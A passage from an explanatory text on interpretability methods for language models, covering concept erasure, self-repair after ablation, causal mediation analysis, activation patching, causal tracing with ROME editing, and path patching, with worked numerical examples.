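3. Train a new probe on the new activations. It will often still succeed, because the same information is also present in other directions.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label every time.

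For example, if h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 3, and the new activation is (5, 0) − 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Its product with w is zero, so this probe can no longer extract any information from it. The researchers then pass the new activations to the rest of the network and measure how much its performance drops.

Any large deletion could hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it hurt performance more than removing the random directions did. To check whether they had removed too much, they gave the network back the correct label for each word and retrained only the final prediction step. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

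"Amnesic Probing" tested six properties in BERT, which predicts words from their context, by removing each one from the model's 768-dimensional final layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
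|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries easily, scoring about 84% where guessing would have given 59%, but removing this information slightly raised the model's accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers gave the coarse tags back.

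The pattern of errors is also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information and is unlikely to result from random damage. In a version of the experiment that hid the target word, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

### How much the BERT results support

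The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks from the drop in accuracy from 94% to 7%. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random left an accuracy of only 12%. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, so the procedure had also removed a good deal of other information. With the target word hidden, the procedure nominally removed 820 directions, more than the layer has, and targeted and random removal both gave an accuracy of 4.67%. A gap of five points with the word visible, and none with it hidden, is weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for predicting words, though the conclusion may be true.

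They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for the task. Critics of probing often find this claim useful, but it rests on six data points. The paper prints the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible unless it is a percentage. Recomputing it from the table gives an absolute value of about 0.09, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.871. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could detect only a very strong relationship.

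The measure of importance is also doubtful, because it does not account for the random control. Dependency labels rank as the most important property mainly because the procedure removed almost the whole layer to erase them. Subtracting the damage caused by random removal gives a correlation of about 0.58 from the same table. This is not significant either, but the reported absence of a correlation does depend on how one scores the damage.

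The finding about phrase boundaries survives these objections because it does not depend on comparing all six properties, but it holds only under certain conditions. With the target word hidden, as it mostly was during BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. In that setting, phrase boundaries also mattered more in the middle layers than elsewhere, so BERT probably uses them somewhere. The experiment shows that a property can be plainly decodable at the final layer without the prediction depending on it there.

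Probing and removal can also point to different layers. With the word masked, removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions most around layer 3 or at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. Choosing the layer with the best probe would have missed the effect around layer 3.

### Erasing less

Iterative nullspace projection removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Making the average for singular words equal the average for plural words is therefore enough to hide grammatical number from linear probes.

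The paper derives the smallest edit that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺ · P · W · (x − μ)

μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which they vary together with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x. For a property with two values, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this removes at most one direction, where Elazar and colleagues removed 22 or 36. By the same reasoning, it would remove at most 40 directions for the 41 dependency labels, instead of 738. A newer method, SPLINCE, adds the condition that the edit must leave intact the activation's covariance with the answer to the main task.

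LEACE guarantees erasure only against linear classifiers. Suppose one entry h of the activation is +1 or −1 for singular words and +3 or −3 for plural words, with both signs equally common. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the absolute value of h always reveals whether the word is singular or plural, and an MLP layer can compute it as max(0, h) + max(0, −h). *LEACE* suggests that nonlinear erasure may not be necessary, since networks seem to encode many features linearly, but this is an assumption about the network that the proof does not cover.

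Erasing a property at one layer may not keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the word, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *LEACE* therefore applies its edit at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

An intervention on a property should change that property completely and leave everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores these aims separately, as completeness C and selectivity S, each between 0 and 1. (This selectivity has nothing to do with that of the image units.) It combines them as

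reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with completeness 1 and selectivity 0.2 has a reliability of 0.33, well below the two values' average of 0.6. The formula gives low scores to interventions that do well on only one measure because their results are hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful intervention can remove more of the property but can also damage other representations, and then nobody can tell which of the two changed the model's behaviour.

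*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these scores to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its intervention was fully complete and more reliable than three older ones on most of the grammatical tests, though an older method was more selective on one of them. The scores come from further probes that measure what the intervention changed, so they don't reflect damage that those probes can't detect, and better interventions won't remove this limit.

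### The hydra effect

Even a clean removal can have a small effect on an important component, because later parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers recompute.

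In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose an input. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

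Some late MLP layers also contributed to the recovery. Normally they push the logit of the leading answer down. When the attention layer that supported the answer was gone, they pushed less. A simple model shows how either response can hide an ablation. Let u be a number that depends on the prompt, let the layer write x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the contribution of the later layers:

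- With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x = u, and becomes u if x is missing. The output is u before and after the ablation.
- With erasure, f = −x. The output is 0 before and after the ablation.

In both cases the direct effect of the layer is u and the total effect of removing it is zero.

In the real model, the compensation was only partial. The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23, the size of the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response, and nearly all of that response came from the MLP layers. Earlier researchers had seen "backup" heads in a smaller model and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. The larger model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

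*The Hydra Effect* warns against relying on older ablation studies, such as that of Morcos and colleagues, because a network may be more likely to withstand the loss of a more important component.

### Self-repair in single heads

Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, in several families of models. They define

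self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many late-layer heads of every model family tested, but the amount varied from token to token. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

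Some of this is a by-product of arithmetic. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains in the stream counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They had at first assumed that self-repair was in some sense purposeful, and this finding made them more cautious.

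Later MLP layers can also compensate for a removed component, often through a few neurons. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In one test on Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the repairing neurons change from prompt to prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so there is no fixed set of repair neurons to switch off before removing the head.

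It is unknown why models repair themselves after a component is removed. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer corrects the errors left in the answer built up so far in the residual stream, so a later head does a job if an earlier one has not. They found that some heads contributed less when their own output was fed back into their input, as if the job were already done. However, the heads of the induction circuit do not seem to be repaired in this way.

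### Reducing the problem

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation because it disturbs the length of the residual stream most. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, zero ablation shrank the LayerNorm divisor every time, mean ablation 99% of the time and resample ablation 91% of the time. Researchers can hold the divisor at its original value to remove the part of self-repair that comes from the change in the divisor. They can also keep later layers closer to their normal state by replacing a head's output along only one of its paths through the network.

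Reporting direct and total effects side by side also helps, because a large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation. Removing several components together can reveal duplicates that single ablations miss, as it did with the image units. But the number of combinations grows quickly, so researchers need some idea beforehand of which components might replace each other.

Rushing and Nanda's findings are fairly reassuring for circuit analysis. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether each component matters, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Those will still stand out even if repair hides 70% of their effect. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components and on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete. On such prompts, ablating a head may show no effect even if the head contributed heavily to the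 output in the intact run.

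## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a component

Ablation measures what a model loses without a component, whereas mediation analysis starts from a change in the input. If changing one word of a prompt changes the model's answer, researchers can use mediation analysis to measure how much of that effect passed through a given head, neuron or layer.

### The drug and the aspirin

Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took this example from Pearl and applied it to language models, with the change of prompt in place of the drug and a component of the network in place of the aspirin.

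Let x be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. Let M(x) be the amount of aspirin the patient then takes, and Y(x, m) the patient's health with treatment x and an amount m of aspirin. Pearl's definitions are

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would without it. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would with it. Nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken with the drug, but researchers can run a transformer on both prompts and record the mediator's value on each.

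The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a drug that works only together with aspirin. The treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is 0 too.

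*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) defines the indirect effect differently. The patient gets the drug in both cases, and only the aspirin changes:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

This equals 1 for the patient who needs both, and adding it to the natural direct effect always gives the total effect. So the size of an indirect effect can depend on whether one measures it with or without the drug.

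### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave a model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and computed

y = p(he) / p(she)

For a profession that people associate with men, they put the probability of "she" on top instead, so a value below 1 always means that the model prefers the stereotypical pronoun. Then they replaced the profession with a word of the opposite gender to the stereotype, here "man":

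| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Because y varies a lot between prompts, they measured effects as proportional changes. Write z for the mediator, for example one neuron at the position of the profession:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, with z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

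natural indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect for this prompt is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (With unrounded ratios, it would be nearer 94.) If copying one neuron's value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

The total effect includes both the model's bias and its ordinary association of "man" with "he". A model with no preference after "nurse" would have y = 1 there, but it should still prefer "he" after "man". If its value for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would still be 12.1.

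### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues studied attention using sentences from the Winobias dataset, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and treated each head's attention weights as a mediator.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researchers selected heads one at a time, each time adding the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all 144 includes some cancellation, and a set chosen for its large effect can match it with far fewer heads.

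The researchers compared these results with a copy of GPT-2 small that had random weights. On Winobias, the total effect was 0.07 for the random model and 0.25 for the trained model. On the profession prompts, it was 0.12 for the random model and 112 for the trained model. The random model's indirect effects were also not concentrated in a few middle-layer heads, so training produced both the bias and its concentration. The 0.25 is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped the sentences with negative or small total effects. On all 160 sentences, the trained model's total effect was about 0.12.

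Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other candidate. Vig had already linked one of these heads to pronouns in 2019 by looking at attention maps. Inspection had identified a head worth testing, and the intervention then measured its effect.

The heads worked mostly independently, since their separate effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect. Neurons seemed to amplify each other. On the profession prompts, the separate effects of GPT-2 small's neurons summed to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3. Using the ratio p(he) / p(she) exaggerates this difference, because contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, seven neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1, which sum to 7, but a joint effect of 2⁷ − 1 = 127. The effects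 on Winobias are small enough that adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so some of the amplification may be real.

They also found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they had not expected in a nonlinear model. Two other left-to-right language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, gave similar results for attention. Results for BERT and related models were mixed. In BERT-large, the effects looked sparse under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

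### Activation patching

Setting a mediator to its value from another prompt is activation patching, now a standard tool of circuit analysis. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and call for different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). Call one the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the model on both and save the activations and outputs.
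3. Run the model again on one of the prompts, the base. At one component, replace the activation with the saved one from the other prompt, the source, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved, for instance by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

When the corrupted prompt is the base, researchers often put the result on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full recovery):

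effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, patching the component has restored (1 + 4) / 8, or about 63%, of the gap between the two prompts.

Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt locates those that represent the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates those that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

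This precision also means that patching can't reveal anything the two prompts share. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", components that prepare the model to name a country do the same thing in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without them.

### Breaking the answer and restoring it

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. In noising, they copy corrupted activations into the clean run and check whether the model stops giving the right answer. In denoising, they copy clean activations into the corrupted run and check whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

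Two small networks show why. Each has components A and B, which equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an output of 1 is the right answer. The AND network outputs 1 only if both components are 1. The OR network, the earlier example of overdetermination, outputs 1 if at least one component is 1.

| Run | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
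| Clean prompt, A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, A set to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, A and B set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND network, noising either A or B breaks the answer, so each is necessary. Denoising only one of them has no effect, so neither is sufficient. In the OR network, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer, so each is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who used only noising would find both components in the AND network and neither in the OR network, and one who used only denoising would find the reverse.

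A null result is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output after denoising as evidence that the relevant information was elsewhere. In the AND network this would be wrong, because the output depends on A as much as on anything else.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, in which the contributions of A and B add up. Running both noising and denoising can help to tell the arrangements apart. If only noising detects a component, it suggests an AND; if only denoising does, it suggests an OR; and if both do, it suggests a sum. According to the paper, most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR arrangements. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two directions for this reason.

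The patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin behaves like an AND network. Measuring the indirect effect without the drug corresponds to denoising and gives 0, while measuring it with the drug corresponds to noising and gives 1. The total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects, as Vig and colleagues define them, exactly when these two measurements agree. Vig and colleagues found that the total and the sum were nearly equal, which suggests that the direction of patching made little difference for the heads they tested.

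"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value comes from a run in which the head and the embeddings were also clean and so already includes their effects. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which all the necessary information passes, rather than the whole circuit.

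### Causes that single patches miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates overdetermination with the philosophers' example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. The same can happen less obviously in a network when two neurons both push a third towards its maximum. Removing one of them barely changes the third neuron's activation, because the other is enough to keep it near that maximum.

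Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Self-repair is a case of preemption, since the backup component becomes important only when the main one is missing. Researchers can look for it by ablating the components they have already found and testing again. Overdetermination is harder to find, because ablating one component at a time doesn't reveal the right pair. Mueller recommends both ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not.

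It isn't clear how much overdetermination matters in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components have the same effect, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

The other problem that Mueller raises is that causal dependence need not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A network can have the same structure:

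b := a and y := 1 − a + b

With a = 1, b is 1 and y is 1. Setting b to 0 lowers y to 0, so y depends on b. Setting a to 0 also makes b 0, but y stays at 1. If we keep only the components that change the output when set to 0, we discard a and can't explain where b gets its value.

Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M. Earlier researchers had traced how the model continues numbered lists and found a sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item. Their circuit had nothing leading into this feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the feature's own activation instead of the model's output, and found a chain running from features for particular numbers in the first layer, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The new graph also contained features for citations in a certain format, which probably reflect the sample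 texts more than counting. Including every local cause would make a circuit unreadable, so researchers have to decide how many to keep.

Mueller expects dependence in neural networks to be non-transitive in most cases, because a component rarely controls a later one completely and information usually has many routes around any one component. This is an argument for a default assumption, not a measurement of how often transitivity fails.

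### Where a model looks up a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of denoising they called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. It needs only one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". To corrupt the prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". Then they ran the model on the noisy embeddings and restored one clean activation at a time.

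Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. This effect was the new finding, since large effects from activations just before the prediction were expected. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP layers' contributions brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's brought back only 1.6.

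Meng and colleagues also held the MLP outputs at the end of the subject at their corrupted values while they restored the residual stream. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so the early activations had acted through the later MLP layers. The researchers proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries those properties to the end of the prompt.

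To test this, they edited the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject serves as the key, and the vector W · k is the value that the layer returns. ROME first searches for a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

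where C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text and Λ is scaled so that Ŵ · k = v. This inserts the new fact with as little disturbance to other keys as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on this measure alone says little about whether the theory behind ROME is right. Meng and colleagues relied more on whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left other facts alone.

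### Editing a fact somewhere else

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this fact by fact instead of on average, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, at each of several layers, they compared the tracing effect with how well ROME inserted a false answer.

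The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But the finding held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. It did best on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better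 than following the trace.

Tracing may still have located the facts correctly, because every layer adds to the residual stream and an edit at one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 8 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, although layer 6 never held the original fact. Hase and colleagues hypothesized: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

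Hase and colleagues therefore think that tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the model's output. This reading seems better, but it still weakens the case for localisation. A successful edit shows that changing a layer is sufficient to change the answer, not that the model's usual answer comes from that layer, so ROME's success can't confirm the tracing result.

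In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that such edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a localised edit's success is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

### What to corrupt and what to measure

Neither result shows that the trace itself was wrong. Zhang and Nanda (2023) challenged it more directly in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by varying the details of the method. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts so that they could corrupt a prompt by swapping its subject for another real one instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced the familiar peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but swapping subjects made the peak two to five times weaker, depending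 on how many layers they restored together.

Meng and colleagues restored a window of adjacent MLP layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint restoration gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as high. Layers can have a joint effect that none of them has alone, so the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

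Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Some of the model's heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, their average attention to "Mary" was 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" instead. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. It also made one early head, which other evidence shows to be helpful, appear to harm performance.

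Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave more concentrated results than adding noise. The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three in almost every version of the test.

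The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. On the factual prompts with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. How much a logit increase raises a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but one of 30% to about 76%.

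Measuring probability can also miss components that push the right answer down. In the experiment with names, the corrupted model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03, so the metric missed one head of this kind. The logit difference has no such floor, and components that raise the logits of all names equally don't affect it. But it also rises if a patch damages the model and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

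### Current advice

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise where possible, and measuring the logit difference instead of probability. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, but also suggest computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They suggest starting with large components, such as the residual stream at a layer, then moving on to heads and neurons. They prefer to explore with prompts that differ narrowly, then confirm a finished hypothesis with prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

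The evidence for this advice is limited. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Heimersheim and Nanda draw mainly on their own experience. Later guidance has mostly added safeguards rather than changed the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation and with patching along single paths, repeating the patching on families of prompts not used in the search, and running control patches on unrelated activations. Wang and Veitch used random locations as a control of this kind. Without that control, the edit would have looked like strong evidence for their chosen location.

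## From single components to circuits

Patching components one at a time gives a list of those that matter, with a score for each. An account of a mechanism also has to say how they are connected, and the list doesn't contain that. Let x be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and compare two networks with components a, b and c:

Network 1: a := x, b := a, c := x and y := b + c

Network 2: a := x, b := x, c := a and y := b + c

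On the clean prompt, y is 2 in both networks. Corrupting any one component lowers y to 1, and restoring any one component in the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 1. Noising and denoising therefore give the two networks identical scores, although a acts through b in Network 1 and through c in Network 2. To tell them apart, a researcher can corrupt only what b receives from a. This lowers y to 1 in Network 1 and changes nothing in Network 2.

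### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a way of doing this in transformers, which they called path patching. It works because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so one term of the sum can change for one reader only. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a head h affects the answer by way of the query of a later head r:

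1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give h its activation from the new prompt, and hold every other attention head at its original value.
3. Save the query that r computes from this altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more with r's query set to the saved value, and let everything after r compute as usual.
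5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route from h to r that passes through a third head. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so they still count a route through an MLP as direct. Another study could choose to define a direct connection differently.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Two layers with a residual stream compute

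y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each occurrence its own copy makes it possible to change one path and leave the rest alone:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it. If every copy of the input is 1, then y = 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the path through both layers accounts for 8 of the 12. Ablating f₀ entirely would lower y by 10, because it would also remove the 2 that f₀ adds directly to the output. The number of copies grows exponentially with the number of layers, which limits how far researchers can take this expansion. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test of a whole explanation, also relies on the expansion.

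A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. To test it, researchers feed an unrelated input to all the other paths and measure the average change in the output. They divide this by the average change when every path gets an unrelated input, then subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to the induction circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the textbook version, one head marks each token with its predecessor, and a later head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. On ordinary web text, this version explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and letting the match use several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. The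 researchers then looked at the words on which the patched model did worst, and found that one of the heads also seemed to copy words that tend to recur, such as names, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this behaviour brought the figure to 73.5%.

### A circuit for finding the right name

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, the task Zhang and Nanda later used to test patching methods. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than that of the subject, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of sentences.

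A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule. In the table, "end" is the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

| Class | Heads | Typical attention | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Word after first "John" → first "John" | Record which word came before |
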